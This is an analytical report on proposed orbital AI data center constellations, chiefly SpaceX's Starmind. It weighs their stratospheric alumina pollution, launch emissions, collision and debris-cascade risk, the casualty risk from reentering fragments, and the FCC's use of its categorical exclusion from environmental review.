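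Every row is above the 10,000-tonne load that Maloney and colleagues modeled. The 3,000 kg satellites are the most realistic case because that is SpaceX's own figure. If all of them reentered, they would release about 1,900 to 8,100 times as much aluminum as meteors do. The ratio is smaller when all meteor material is counted, since most of it is iron, silicon and magnesium. NOAA estimates that total at about 10,000 tonnes, so the satellites' alumina would be roughly 7 to 31 times the natural dust.

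Every figure is proportional to the share of aluminum in the satellites, so all of them would be half as large if Starmind satellites were only 15 percent aluminum. The upper figures would fall by a third if 40 percent of each satellite reached the ground, which an estimate in the petition suggests is possible.

Futurism's *Crash and Burn* reports astronomers' warning that a million satellites could leave a billion kilograms (a million tonnes) of alumina in the atmosphere. If particles stay for two to four years, as in Maloney's model, the 3,000 kg satellites would keep between about 140,000 and 1.2 million tonnes aloft at any time. The astronomers' figure is possible but near the top of that range. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) calls Maloney's 10,000 tonnes "tiny" next to Elon Musk's goal of 1 to 10 million tonnes a year. That comparison overstates the gap,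 because Maloney's figure is the mass of alumina and Musk's is the mass of whole satellites.

Multiplying the temperature changes in Maloney and colleagues' study by 7 or 31 would not reliably predict the full fleet's effect, because particles would collide more often and grow larger with more alumina in the air. Larger particles fall out sooner and can have the opposite effect on the climate. By this estimate, the full fleet would be well outside the conditions that Maloney and colleagues studied.

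It also shows how soon a growing fleet would reach those conditions. If each satellite weighed three tonnes and reentered after five years, a fleet of between about 33,000 and 139,000 would be enough to release 10,000 tonnes of alumina a year. A fleet that size would be 3 to 14 percent of the number of satellites SpaceX asked for.

### SpaceX's plan to measure the effects as it grows

In its March reply to critics, SpaceX said it was reasonable to ask about launches and reentries, given the "current gaps in scientific understanding" of how satellites burn up. It offered to time some reentries so that scientists could observe them, and to work with NASA, the National Science Foundation and the European Space Agency on better models.

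The timed reentries could be useful to researchers, who have rarely been able to watch a satellite burn up with the right instruments in place. They would learn more if SpaceX also told them exactly what each satellite contained. Marais and Barker are asking companies for that kind of information. Boley, who was not part of their study, thinks there must be a way to provide it while protecting trade secrets.

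SpaceX's offer to start with a small fleet and measure the effects is less reassuring, because it could find no clear harm from its first satellites and still cause harm with later ones. Suppose it started with 10,000 three-tonne satellites. After five years, about 2,000 would burn up each year, leaving roughly 700 to 3,100 tonnes of alumina. Scientists could easily detect the metal, since the instrument Murphy and colleagues used can pick up some new elements from less than 100 kg a year worldwide. But they might not be able to detect its effects, because the changes in heating were small even in Maloney's model, which had at least three times as much alumina.

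Timing is another problem because a satellite pollutes the air mainly when it burns up at the end of its life, and the particles then take months or years to build up in the stratosphere. If SpaceX kept launching while it waited for results, most of the pollution from the satellites already in orbit would still be to come. SpaceX could limit it only by keeping some of them from reentering.

A monitoring plan also needs regular measurements from someone other than SpaceX. In *Assessing the Atmospheric Impact of Satellite Re-Entry in the Large Constellation Era*, the Secure World Foundation (2026) asked the US National Academies to prioritize, for 2028 to 2037, sustained sampling of metals in the stratosphere and more laboratory tests of how spacecraft materials burn. On that schedule, SpaceX could have a large fleet in orbit before the measurements were well established.

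### Would orbital data centers avoid emissions on the ground?

SpaceX argues that its orbital data centers would be cleaner than those on the ground, mainly because they would run on solar power. It also told the FCC that a fully reusable Starship would cut carbon emissions per tonne launched, need less manufacturing and leave no upper stages to throw away. Reusing the upper stage would keep its metal out of the atmosphere, but the stage would still produce nitrogen oxides when it reenters after each flight.

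Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* partly supports SpaceX. It concludes that orbital data centers cause fewer "ongoing" environmental harms than data centers powered by the grid or by on-site gas generators. The word "ongoing" excludes most of the harm from an orbital data center, which comes from launching it and disposing of it.

*Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit* (2025) also counted those stages. It compared the carbon emissions of computing in orbit and on the ground over the whole life of the equipment, and found that computing in orbit emitted more, up to ten times as much, even on optimistic assumptions. Launch and reentry accounted for most of the difference. This is the most direct evidence against SpaceX's claim, but the study came out before SpaceX had given any details of Starmind. Its result also depends heavily on how much computing power each tonne of satellite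 provides.

On the figures now available, the carbon dioxide from launches looks modest for the amount of electricity the fleet would use. Fast Company Middle East reports that a Starship burns about 1,000 tonnes of methane per launch, which would produce 2,750 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Impakter's *Data centres in space* gives a higher figure of 5,490 tonnes. At that higher figure, the 6,000 launches a year needed to maintain the full fleet would emit about 33 million tonnes, roughly 80 times the carbon dioxide from all orbital launches in 2024. But a fleet running at 120 GW would use about 1,050 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the launches would add about 31 grams per kilowatt-hour, compared with around 400 grams from a gas power plant.

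The result is very different if the launch figure includes other pollutants. Space.com gives 76,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for one Starship launch. Burning the methane accounts for less than 4 percent of that, so the rest presumably includes soot and water vapor high in the atmosphere. At that rate, the launches would add about 430 grams per kilowatt-hour, slightly more than the gas plant emits. SpaceX's claim therefore depends mainly on how much soot Starship produces and what the soot does in the stratosphere, and both are still uncertain.

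Neither figure includes the emissions from making the satellites or the materials lost when the satellites are retired. Ars Technica's *SpaceX’s orbital data centers would create a new category of e-waste* (2026) points out that the plan would send large amounts of valuable material into space, where nobody can recycle it. A carbon total also excludes any damage to the ozone layer.

The comparison with a gas plant is also the most favorable one for SpaceX. A data center on the ground can run on solar, wind or nuclear power, and compared with those sources, the launches alone could cancel out the advantage of orbit. The satellites would prevent emissions on the ground only if they led companies to build fewer data centers there. If demand for AI is as large as SpaceX and Blue Origin told the FCC, companies might well build data centers in both places.

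## Collisions, debris and falling fragments

A satellite that fails in orbit can no longer steer, and other satellites can collide with it until air drag brings it down. If it doesn't burn up completely, its fragments can hit people on the ground.

### How crowding raises the risk

Satellites in circular orbits at different heights do not meet, so the risk depends mainly on how many objects share an altitude band. If they move at random and cannot steer, the number of collisions is roughly:

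collisions per second = N²σV / 2U

N is the number of objects, σ is the target area for a collision between two of them, V is their average speed on impact, and U is the volume of the band. N is squared because each object can hit any of the others, so ten times as many objects would lead to about a hundred times as many collisions.

SpaceX could put half its fleet between 946 and 1,002 km, a band with a volume of about 38 billion cubic kilometers. Based on the dimensions in its May letter to the FCC, the bodies of two tumbling satellites would have a collision cross-section of about 200 square meters. *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (Lewis, 2026) uses an average impact speed of 7.5 km a second. With these figures, 1,000 dead satellites in the band would collide with one another about 0.6 times a year, and 10,000 about 60 times a year.

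Working satellites are much safer because their operator flies them in formation to keep them apart, and moves them when another object is likely to come too close. SpaceX told the FCC that its satellites made about 40 such maneuvers each in 2025. At that rate, a million satellites would make 40 million a year, or more than one a second. The rate per satellite would probably rise as orbits filled up.

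Steering cannot prevent collisions between two dead satellites, or with debris too small to track. Steering also sometimes fails, and Lewis assumes that it prevents 99 percent of collisions. If half a million working satellites shared the band with 1,000 dead ones, working satellites would hit dead ones about 600 times a year without steering, and about six times with steering at that rate. SpaceX might do better, since it says it moves its satellites at a lower predicted collision risk than any other operator does.

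### Why height matters so much

The air at 500 km is dense enough to slow a dead satellite and bring it down, but at 900 km it is more than 100 times thinner. The table shows how long a dead Starmind satellite would take to fall.

| Starting height | Time to fall |
|---|---|
| 500 km | 2 to 6 months |
| 550 km | 1.2 years |
| 585 km | 1.9 years |
| 700 km | 4 to 12 years |
| 900 km | 40 to 120 years |
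| 1,000 km | 90 to 280 years |

The figures for 550 and 585 km are SpaceX's. The others are rough estimates. Those for lower altitudes use a standard model of the atmosphere at average solar activity, and those for higher altitudes scale up SpaceX's figures. Starmind satellites would fall unusually fast because their large, light solar panels create a lot of drag. If a satellite lost its panels, the body would take about eight times as long to fall.

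SpaceX's other disposal option is to raise old satellites to higher orbits. This would move them out of the busy altitude bands, but satellites left above 2,000 km would stay there for thousands of years.

### How many satellites would die in orbit

Lewis cites counts by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who found that 1.3 percent of all Starlink satellites launched had failed, compared with 0.3 percent for OneWeb, another internet constellation. A million satellites would leave 13,000 dead ones at Starlink's rate and 3,000 at OneWeb's. If SpaceX replaced the fleet every five years, another 2,600 would fail each year at Starlink's rate.

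Below 600 km, dead satellites would fall within two years, so no more than about 1,000 would be in orbit at a time. Near 1,000 km, half the fleet would leave about 1,300 dead satellites a year, and hardly any would come down. After 15 years, about 20,000 would have built up there, more than all the active satellites in orbit today.

This is probably too high, because few of Starlink's failures have affected a satellite's ability to steer or leave orbit, according to Lewis. If only a tenth of failures did, about 2,000 dead satellites would accumulate near 1,000 km in 15 years. By the formula above, they would still collide with one another two or three times a year.

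In its March reply to critics, SpaceX said it had only one inactive satellite in orbit after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation. That good record is partly due to how low Starlink satellites fly. Most of the dead ones have already fallen, so the number still in orbit is lower than the number that have failed. SpaceX also plans to release new satellites at low altitudes first, so that any with serious faults fall quickly. This would remove satellites that fail early, but not those that break down after years at 1,000 km.

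### Small risks multiplied by a million

Regulators mostly assess risk one satellite at a time. According to Lewis, they treat a satellite's risk of hitting a large object as zero for as long as it can steer. *A simplified engineering algorithm for collision risk assessment and classification* (2026) illustrates how assessing satellites individually can miss a cheap satellite that faces little risk itself but does more than anything else to make a crowded band dangerous.

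SpaceX's own figures show the same effect. It told the FCC that a dead satellite below 600 km would have a 1 in 3,800 to 1 in 1,400 chance of hitting a large object before it fell. At Starlink's failure rate, about 520 satellites a year would die at those heights, which would mean one collision every four or five years. SpaceX excluded the solar panels, which make up seven-eighths of the satellite's area, from its odds because its tests suggested that hits on them produce little debris.

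SpaceX also aims for a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 that a small piece of debris will leave a satellite unable to dispose of itself. The FCC's limit is 1 in 100. Across a million satellites, SpaceX's goal would allow up to 100 such losses and the FCC's limit up to 10,000.

### The Kessler cascade

In 1978 the NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais predicted in *Collision Frequency of Artificial Satellites* that collisions could create a belt of debris around the Earth. When two satellites collide, they break into fragments, some of which hit other satellites and create more fragments. If collisions create debris faster than air drag removes it, the amount keeps growing. People now call this a Kessler cascade, or Kessler syndrome.

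Lewis assumes each breakup produces 112 fragments heavy enough to destroy another satellite. The first collision between two intact satellites, an American Iridium and a dead Russian Cosmos, happened in 2009. That collision and two other breakups, one caused by a Chinese missile test in 2007, had left 2,597 tracked fragments still in low orbit in May 2026, according to *A simplified engineering algorithm*.

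A cascade of collisions would be slow at first, and part of low Earth orbit may already be crowded enough for one to begin. In 2001, Kessler and Phillip Anz-Meador found that there were already too many objects near 900 and 1,400 km for the amount of debris to remain stable. In 2025, Lewis and Kessler found that the whole region between 520 and 1,000 km was unstable. Lewis now considers that result too pessimistic, because he and Kessler treated thousands of working Starlink satellites as if they could not steer. The European Space Agency (ESA) warned in 2026 that a cascade could eventually make some regions too dangerous to use, according to Greenwood (2026), in *SpaceX's million-satellite plan sparks fears of collisions in space*. ESA expects debris to keep increasing even if nobody launches another satellite.

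In July 2026 Lewis published a version of the model that allows for steering and applied it to 16 constellations. For each one he calculated two limits on the number of satellites. Above the "unstable" limit, fragments increase until they level off at a higher number. Above the "runaway" limit, they keep increasing indefinitely. All four fleets covered by the July petition could exceed the runaway limit:

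| Fleet | Assumed satellites | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starmind | 575 kg or 3,000 kg | Above the runaway limit |
| Starcloud | 50 kg | Below the runaway limit |
| Starcloud | 100 kg | Just above the runaway limit |
| Project Sunrise | 490 kg, with 300 of them at 1,800 km | Above both limits, which are under 8 satellites |
| Stampede | 490 kg | Above the unstable limit (4,845) but below the runaway limit (40,272) |
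| Stampede | 575 kg, with larger panels | Above the runaway limit (16,824) |

The 50 kg assumed for Starcloud comes from its first test satellite, and a commercial data center would probably be much heavier.

Lewis made several assumptions that favor the companies: each fleet encounters no older debris or rival satellites, only 1 percent of satellites fail, and every avoidance maneuver works as planned. However, the model spreads satellites evenly through a band instead of tracking each one. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organization, considers Lewis's approach too simple and prefers the more detailed models that NASA and ESA use, according to an article quoted by Simanaitis (2026).

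That objection matters most for fleets close to a limit, such as Starcloud with small satellites. The result for Starmind is firmer, since it stayed the same when Lewis replaced a Starlink-sized satellite with one more than five times as heavy. But the model does not predict when the debris would become dangerous. "Runaway" describes what happens over unlimited time, and SpaceX could stop launching if collisions became common. At 1,000 km, however, much of the debris already there would stay in orbit for decades or centuries after the company's license ended.

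Lewis's results also suggest that satellites are safer if they steer all the way down to the atmosphere than if they shut down and drift for up to five years. They also suggest that longer-lasting satellites reduce the risk, because operators need fewer replacements and so fewer satellites pass through the lower orbits on their way up or down. When Lewis treated two Eutelsat fleets as one, the combined fleet exceeded the runaway limit with satellites that lasted five years, but not with satellites that lasted eight.

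### NASA's comments on the applications

NASA sent the FCC comments on three of the four applications, and DarkSky International, Environment America, and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility quoted them in their petition. On March 4 NASA wrote that it was "unclear" whether SpaceX's plans were "scalable and sustainable". SpaceX had given few details on how many satellites would reenter, how many it would raise above 2,000 km, or when. According to the petitioners, NASA also said that SpaceX's promises to limit debris "cannot be considered viable".

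Blue Origin's application had no debris plan. NASA said on April 30 that without one, and with so little technical detail, it could not tell whether the company's safety measures would be enough. NASA said it lacked the information to calculate Starcloud's collision risk, and that the uncertainty made it harder to plan its own missions.

NASA also needed SpaceX's orbits and launch schedule to work out when its own rockets could pass safely through the fleet, and it worried that the satellites' laser links could disturb sensitive instruments in space. SpaceX promised to share its schedules and orbits with NASA before the satellites began operating, and pointed out that the two already cooperated to protect the International Space Station.

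SpaceX's May letter answered some of NASA's questions but left out collision figures for the higher orbits, where the risk is greatest.

### How to calculate the risk to people on the ground

Analysts estimate the danger from falling fragments by calculating a casualty expectation, the average number of people the fragments would injure or kill. For each fragment, they multiply the area in which it could hit someone by the number of people per square meter under the satellite's path, then add up the results.

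The Aerospace Corporation used this method in a study published as the FAA's *Risks Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Large Constellations* (2021). It treated a person as a circle with a 34 cm radius and counted any hit of more than 15 joules as a casualty. A 300-gram object moving at 10 meters a second has 15 joules of energy.

An orbit's tilt affects the risk that falling debris will hit someone, because people are not spread evenly over the Earth. *Unnecessary risks created by uncontrolled rocket reentries* (2022) found that objects in orbits tilted at about 30 degrees have a higher expected number of casualties because they spend more time over densely populated areas. About half of SpaceX's satellites could fly in such orbits. A fragment from one of them would be about twice as likely to hit someone as a fragment from a near-polar orbit, according to the Aerospace Corporation's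 figures.

A casualty expectation is an average, so it can be greater than one. If casualties happen independently, the probability of at least one is:

P = 1 − e^−E

E is the casualty expectation. When E is tiny, it almost equals the probability of at least one casualty. An E of 0.0001, the usual US limit for a single object, means a probability of about 1 in 10,000. An E of 0.5 means a 39 percent chance of at least one casualty, and an E of 1 means a 63 percent chance.

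The limit on the risk from one object does not cap the combined risk from a large fleet. Each of the first Starlink satellites had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a casualty, according to the *Report on Mega-Constellations to the Government of Canada* (2021). Each met the standard easily, but 10,000 of them would have been expected to cause 0.5 casualties in total. The FCC approved the satellites before the combined risk came to light, and SpaceX then redesigned them to burn up completely.

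### The 40 percent estimate and the FAA's forecast

In February 2026, Ewan Wright of the University of British Columbia and colleagues published an estimate for eleven planned constellations with 73,369 satellites in total. They found a 40 percent chance of at least one casualty on the ground if each satellite dropped just enough debris to kill someone, as reported by David, in *Satellite megaconstellations continue to grow. Could their debris fall on us?*

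The Aerospace Corporation's method gives nearly the same answer. If each satellite, in a typical orbit, dropped one small fragment, the expected number of casualties would be about 0.51 in total, which implies a 40 percent chance of at least one. This suggests that Wright and colleagues' figure covers every satellite coming down once, which would take several years. The figure also assumes that every satellite would drop a lethal piece, which they did not claim.

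The FAA's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023), a report to Congress, used the Aerospace Corporation's work to forecast that 28,000 dangerous fragments would survive reentry in 2035. It put the expected number of casualties that year at 0.6, a rate of about one person every 20 months. The probability of at least one casualty in the year would be 45 percent.

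The FAA also estimated that the chance of a fragment bringing down an aircraft was 0.0007 per year, or about once in 1,400 years. Such an accident could kill everyone on board.

The forecast assumed about 55,000 satellites, with 9,818 reentering each year. SpaceX's full fleet could add 200,000 reentries a year, or 40,000 if SpaceX brought down only the satellites below 600 km. The table applies the forecast's method to both SpaceX figures.

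| Debris from each Starmind satellite | Expected casualties a year, 40,000 reentries | Expected casualties a year, 200,000 reentries |
|---|---|---|
| None that could injure anyone | 0 | 0 |
| One small lethal fragment | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| The most that the 1 in 10,000 limit allows | 4 | 20 |

In the middle row, the chance of at least one casualty in a year would be about 25 percent with 40,000 reentries and 75 percent with 200,000. These figures assume everyone is outdoors and the satellites come down at random. Roofs would protect many people, and SpaceX could reduce the risk much further by aiming its satellites at empty ocean. It has promised "controlled" reentry for satellites below 600 km, but has not said where they would come down.

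### Do SpaceX's satellites burn up completely?

SpaceX objected to the FAA's forecast, in which Starlink accounted for more than 85 percent of the risk. In a letter dated October 9, 2023, the company called the claims "preposterous, unjustified, and inaccurate", according to ABC17 News. It said its satellites were built to burn up completely and did so.

The Aerospace Corporation had taken an old NASA estimate for Iridium satellites, of about one surviving piece per 100 kg, and applied it to every constellation. SpaceX's best argument, as reported by SpaceNews, was that Iridium satellites were not designed to burn up fully and had little in common with Starlinks. SpaceX also complained that the Aerospace Corporation had never asked for SpaceX's analysis and had counted 7,518 satellites that SpaceX no longer planned to launch. The Aerospace Corporation then contacted SpaceX to review the data.

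The FAA had already accepted part of this argument. It wrote that the increase in risk would be "minimal" if Starlinks did burn up completely, and it suggested checking whether they did. The disagreement was therefore mostly about whether to believe SpaceX's claim that the satellites burn up completely.

SpaceX relied on its own engineering analysis and on the lack of any reported debris from the 358 Starlink satellites that had come down by October 2023. The lack of reports is weak evidence, because most fragments fall into the sea or onto empty land. The Aerospace Corporation counted fewer than 90 reentries since 1960 from which anyone had recovered debris. In early 2025, SpaceX acknowledged that a 2.5 kg piece of aluminum found on a farm in Saskatchewan had come from a Starlink satellite.

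Other finds show that tanks tend to survive reentry. A titanium fuel tank from an Iridium satellite landed in California in 2018, and a pressure tank from a Falcon 9 upper stage was found in Washington State in 2021. As of 2021, the only person known to have been hit was Lottie Williams. A light piece of woven glass fabric from a rocket brushed her shoulder in Tulsa, Oklahoma, without hurting her. Astronomy's *Falling space debris poses an escalating risk as spacecraft get stronger* (2026) reports that, as builders turn to tougher, more heat-resistant materials, many spacecraft are not burning up as predicted.

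In May, the FCC asked SpaceX for the results of NASA's casualty-risk software for Starmind. SpaceX replied that it designs its satellites so that no part lands with more than 15 joules of energy, and that the risk is therefore "considered zero". It did not provide the results, noting that the FCC had not required them from other companies.

SpaceX needs stronger evidence of safe reentry for Starmind than for Starlink. At 3,000 kg, a Starmind satellite would weigh about ten times as much as the Starlinks in the FAA's forecast, and large satellites don't burn up as easily. If it left as much debris per kilogram as in the Iridium estimate, its casualty risk would be at least four times the 1 in 10,000 limit. The 15-joule threshold also does not cover aircraft. The Aerospace Corporation counted one-gram fragments as a hazard to planes, although they would fall with less than one joule of energy.

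Wright and colleagues recommend that regulators assess the combined risk of whole fleets and require independent checks of any claim that a satellite burns up completely. These checks would largely settle the dispute over casualties, but not the one over pollution.

### Debris in the sea

Water covers 71 percent of the Earth, so most surviving fragments would land in the sea. If Starmind satellites burned up as SpaceX says they would, very little debris would reach it. But an estimate in the petition suggests that 40 percent of each satellite could survive. If that much did, and all the satellites reentered, about 170,000 tonnes of debris a year would fall into the sea.

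Aiming satellites at remote parts of the ocean would protect people but put more of the debris in the water. The FAA says that contamination and toxic leaks from reentering objects are very rare, but it reached that view before anyone had proposed a fleet of this size.

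## How the FCC kept satellites out of environmental review

When the July 2026 petition arrived, the FCC presumed under its rules that its licenses had no significant effect on the environment. It had adopted this presumption in 1986, when it licensed few satellites, and had no record of checking whether it suited fleets of thousands of satellites. Opponents of SpaceX's Starlink satellites had challenged the presumption twice in court and lost.

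### The presumption and its exceptions

The presumption was in section 1.1306 of the FCC's regulations. In the 2013 Code of Federal Regulations, FCC actions, with a few exceptions, "are deemed individually and cumulatively to have no significant effect" on the environment. The word "cumulatively" is important for large fleets because it extended the presumption to the combined effect of many licenses.

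The exceptions were in section 1.1307, which the Code of Federal Regulations titles *Actions that may have a significant environmental effect*. An applicant had to prepare an environmental assessment for a facility that:

- would stand in a wilderness area or wildlife preserve, or too low in a floodplain;
- might affect endangered species, their critical habitat or Indian religious sites;
- would harm a historic site;
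- would require major changes to the land, such as filling wetlands or clearing forest;
- would have high-intensity white lights on a tower in a residential neighborhood;
- would expose people to radio waves above the FCC's limits.

The Government Accountability Office's *Satellite Licensing* (2022) notes that most of these exceptions concern effects on the Earth's surface. Only one concerns light, and it applies to lamps on towers. None covers rocket exhaust, burning satellites or debris. The exception for wilderness areas applies to facilities located in them, so it does not cover a satellite that people there can merely see. The exceptions for endangered species and religious sites are broader because they depend on what a facility "may affect", wherever it is. PEER, one of the July petitioners, relied partly on those two in its March filings against SpaceX.

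Two other provisions covered harms that were not on the list. Section 1.1307(c) allowed anyone to petition for an assessment of a particular project. Section 1.1307(d) required the FCC bureau handling an application to call for an assessment, even if no one had petitioned, if it found that the project might have a significant impact.

### One application, step by step

Under these rules, SpaceX's application for Starmind would go through the following steps:

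1. SpaceX compares its plan with the list of exceptions. If it decides that none applies, it files no assessment.
2. The Space Bureau opens the application to comment. Anyone who disagrees with SpaceX can file a petition explaining "in detail" why the project needs environmental study.
3. The Bureau considers the petition and decides whether the license "may" have a significant environmental impact.
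4. If the Bureau decides that it may not, the environmental review ends there. Otherwise, SpaceX has to write an assessment, although it can leave out effects that another agency has taken responsibility for reviewing.
5. The Bureau uses the assessment to decide whether the effects would be significant. If they would be, the FCC has to prepare a full impact statement.

In the main satellite disputes before Starmind, the FCC always stopped at the fourth step without requiring an assessment.

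One weakness of this system is that opponents have to show that there may be harm, while the company has the technical information. In Starmind's case, the FCC stopped taking replies on March 23, but SpaceX did not give the satellite's mass and area until May 29. Its opponents therefore had to write detailed objections without two of the figures they most needed. The Bureau could have made up for this by asking for an assessment itself.

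### The 2022 audit

GAO examined the exclusion because of an academic paper in which Ramon Ryan, then a law student, argued that the FCC was wrong to exclude commercial satellites from review. According to Scientific American's *Satellite Constellations Could Harm the Environment, New Watchdog Report Says*, a congressional staffer passed the paper to Senator Tammy Duckworth of Illinois. She and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii then asked GAO whether the exclusion was still valid.

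GAO reported on November 2, 2022, that the FCC had never reviewed and documented whether the exclusion should apply to large constellations. FCC officials told the auditors that they were "always considering" whether the exclusion was current and appropriate, but could not provide documents showing that they had examined it for large constellations, according to E&E News' *GAO urges review of satellites’ environmental impacts*. GAO criticized the FCC for not showing that the exclusion was justified, but did not conclude that the satellites were harmful or that the exclusion was unlawful.

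GAO recommended that the FCC:

- review whether licensing large constellations normally has no significant effect, and document the result;
- set a schedule for reviewing the exclusion regularly, and publish it;
- publish the factors it uses to decide when a large constellation is an exceptional case that needs study.

The third recommendation would have helped opponents most directly, because without published factors they had to guess what evidence would persuade the FCC to require an assessment.

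The FCC agreed with all three recommendations but did not carry them out. In letters to Congress in May 2023, chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel called the use of NEPA in outer space a "new and novel issue" (FCC, 2023). She expected the FCC to review its own rules after the White House's Council on Environmental Quality finished revising the government-wide rules. Until then, the FCC would keep deciding applications case by case.

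The council finished its revision in the spring of 2024. That October, Communications Daily's *Despite Some Progress, FCC Environmental Review of Satellite Systems Not Expected Soon* (2024) reported that the FCC's review was not expected soon. The council withdrew its regulations in February 2025, and in August the FCC proposed treating space operations as outside NEPA. If that position was correct, the FCC would no longer need to answer GAO's question about the effects of those operations. GAO still listed all three recommendations as open in July 2026, when FCC officials said they had no set timeline. The FCC published its draft rule about two months later.

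### The Starlink orders of 2021 and 2022

The FCC continued to apply the exclusion to Starlink while putting off a review of it. The first of two disputes began when SpaceX asked to fly the rest of its first-generation satellites at lower altitudes. The satellite company Viasat and the organization The Balance Group asked for an environmental assessment. SpaceX replied that the change would reduce the total number of satellites by one.

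The FCC approved the change in April 2021 in its *Order and Authorization and Order on Reconsideration* (2021). The FCC assumed "out of an abundance of caution" that NEPA applied, as PEER later pointed out, but found no need for an assessment. This let it reject the request without deciding whether NEPA covers satellites in orbit, and it used the same approach in later cases.

Viasat and The Balance Group appealed to the D.C. Circuit, which did not decide the environmental question. Katsas (2022) wrote for a three-judge panel in *Viasat, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* that neither challenger was entitled to raise it.

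Viasat had argued that a Starlink satellite might hit something and create debris that might then hit a Viasat satellite. The FCC had estimated the chance of the first collision at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 44 over the next century. Katsas found this chain of events much too speculative. Viasat's higher costs and the loss of business to a competitor were economic harms, which NEPA does not protect against. Viasat also called crowding in orbit an environmental harm, but Katsas did not think that the company or its people had personally suffered from it. He compared Viasat to visitors who want to see elephants at the Bronx Zoo and complain about the treatment of elephants in Sri Lanka. The Balance Group's challenge failed because it gave the court almost no information about its members or its spending.

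The second dispute was over SpaceX's application for a much larger fleet of 29,988 second-generation Starlink satellites. In September 2022, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the International Dark-Sky Association (now DarkSky International) filed a petition under section 1.1307(c) asking the FCC to assess the fleet's environmental effects before committing itself (NRDC and IDA, 2022).

The commissioners adopted the FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2022) on November 29, less than four weeks after GAO published its audit. They approved 7,500 of the satellites and put off a decision on the rest. As before, they assumed that NEPA applied but found that the satellites did not need an assessment. The FCC had agreed to check whether its exclusion suited large constellations, but it applied the exclusion to one of the largest ever proposed before doing that check.

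### *International Dark-Sky Association v. FCC*

The International Dark-Sky Association appealed, and on July 12, 2024, the D.C. Circuit ruled on the environmental claim itself for the first time in a Starlink case. The association avoided The Balance Group's failure by submitting statements from two members, including an astronomy professor who described how light pollution affected his research, teaching and enjoyment of the night sky. The court accepted that this kind of harm was enough to bring a case.

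The association still lost. In *International Dark-Sky Association, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (Rao, 2024), a unanimous panel held that the exclusion covered the license, so SpaceX needed an assessment only if the FCC determined that the satellites might have a significant effect. The judges reviewed whether the FCC had reached a reasonable conclusion and explained it, not whether the satellites would do harm.

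The association's first argument was that the FCC had brushed aside a report on pollution from launches and reentries and on light from the satellites. On pollution, the FCC had relied instead on two European Space Agency studies, which it considered "the most relevant evidence in the record". It preferred them because they dealt specifically with reentering spacecraft, while the association's report emphasized how little scientists knew about emissions from constellations. It also noted that the report considered all 29,988 satellites, though the FCC was licensing only 7,500. Rao found this explanation adequate.

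The first of those reasons is hard to reconcile with *American Bird Conservancy v. FCC*, the 2008 case in which the same court treated conflicting studies as grounds for an assessment. In 2022 the FCC counted scientific uncertainty against the people asking for one. Rao did not discuss the earlier case. The cases may differ because the FCC had demanded proof that towers would cause significant harm, but at least asked whether the satellites might.

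Second, the association argued that the FCC should not have relied on SpaceX's efforts to dim its satellites, and that the need for those efforts was itself evidence of a significant effect. Rao disagreed on both points. SpaceX was changing its hardware and software, working with NASA and the National Science Foundation, and flying the new satellites lower, which makes them less visible at night. The FCC had also added its own conditions. Rao reasoned that if such conditions could trigger an assessment, agencies would have an incentive to leave them out of licenses.

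That part of the ruling is sensible, but it makes the reliability of the promised measures very important. Rao cited a White House regulation that allowed agencies to consider such measures. The White House has since withdrawn that regulation, but she also cited an earlier D.C. Circuit decision that allowed the same thing, so this part of the ruling probably still stands.

The association's last argument was about rocket launches. The FCC had relied on an FAA environmental assessment, which found that SpaceX's launches would have no significant effect. FCC rules allowed this if the other agency had "assumed responsibility" for the review. The association pointed out that the FAA had reviewed the launches, not the satellite license. Rao called this an "overly literal reading" because the FCC had used the FAA's work only for the launches.

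The court applied the FCC's 1986 exclusion as written and reviewed the agency's reasons for not making an exception. It did not decide whether NEPA applies to activities in space, or whether the FCC had been justified in extending the exclusion to large constellations.

### The mirror satellite

On July 9, 2026, one day after the groups filed their petition on orbital data centers, the Space Bureau approved Reflect Orbital's first mirror satellite, Earendil-1. Reflected sunlight was an unwanted side effect of Starlink's satellites, but the California startup wants to sell it at night to solar farms, rescue teams and other customers. The satellite has a steerable mirror 18 meters wide. Its beam would light an area about 5 km across, according to Astronomy's *FCC approves Reflect Orbital filing for mirror in space*. Randolph reports that people inside that area would see a dot up to four times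 as bright as the full Moon.

More than 1,800 people wrote to the FCC, as did scientific, health and environmental organizations. The Bureau noted that about two-thirds of the individual letters seemed to follow templates from DarkSky and another website. The American Astronomical Society filed a formal petition to deny the license.

In the FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2026), the Bureau decided that the mirror was outside the FCC's authority. It reasoned that Congress had authorized the FCC to license radio stations, and that the FCC could also regulate debris because debris threatens radio satellites. But in the Bureau's view, the FCC could not regulate everything else a spacecraft does just because the spacecraft carries a radio. The Bureau cited Supreme Court rulings that the FCC needs a specific legal basis for its rules and cannot rely on the public interest alone.

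The Bureau applied the same reasoning to NEPA. It said the action under review was permission to operate a radio station on certain frequencies, and that the light from the mirror was "too attenuated" from that action to count as one of its effects. The Bureau agreed with the commenters that section 1.1307(c) allowed them to ask for a review, and it treated their objections as petitions under that section but rejected them.

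The Bureau also found that, even if the mirror were within its authority, the commenters had not shown "with specificity" that one satellite, licensed for two years, might have a significant effect. Most of their evidence concerned the fleet of 50,000 mirrors that Reflect Orbital hoped to launch, which the Bureau refused to consider because the company had applied for only one. Olivier Hainaut, the European Southern Observatory astronomer, had calculated that the full fleet could make the night sky three to four times brighter worldwide.

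The fallback argument is stronger than the argument about authority. One short test is much less likely to cause lasting damage than a fleet of 50,000, and the Bureau said it would judge any later application on its own merits. The argument about authority is harder to defend because the Bureau counted the chance to test the mirror as a public benefit but treated the mirror's harms as outside the FCC's authority. If the license is connected closely enough to the mirror for the benefits to count, it is hard to see why the harms should not count too.

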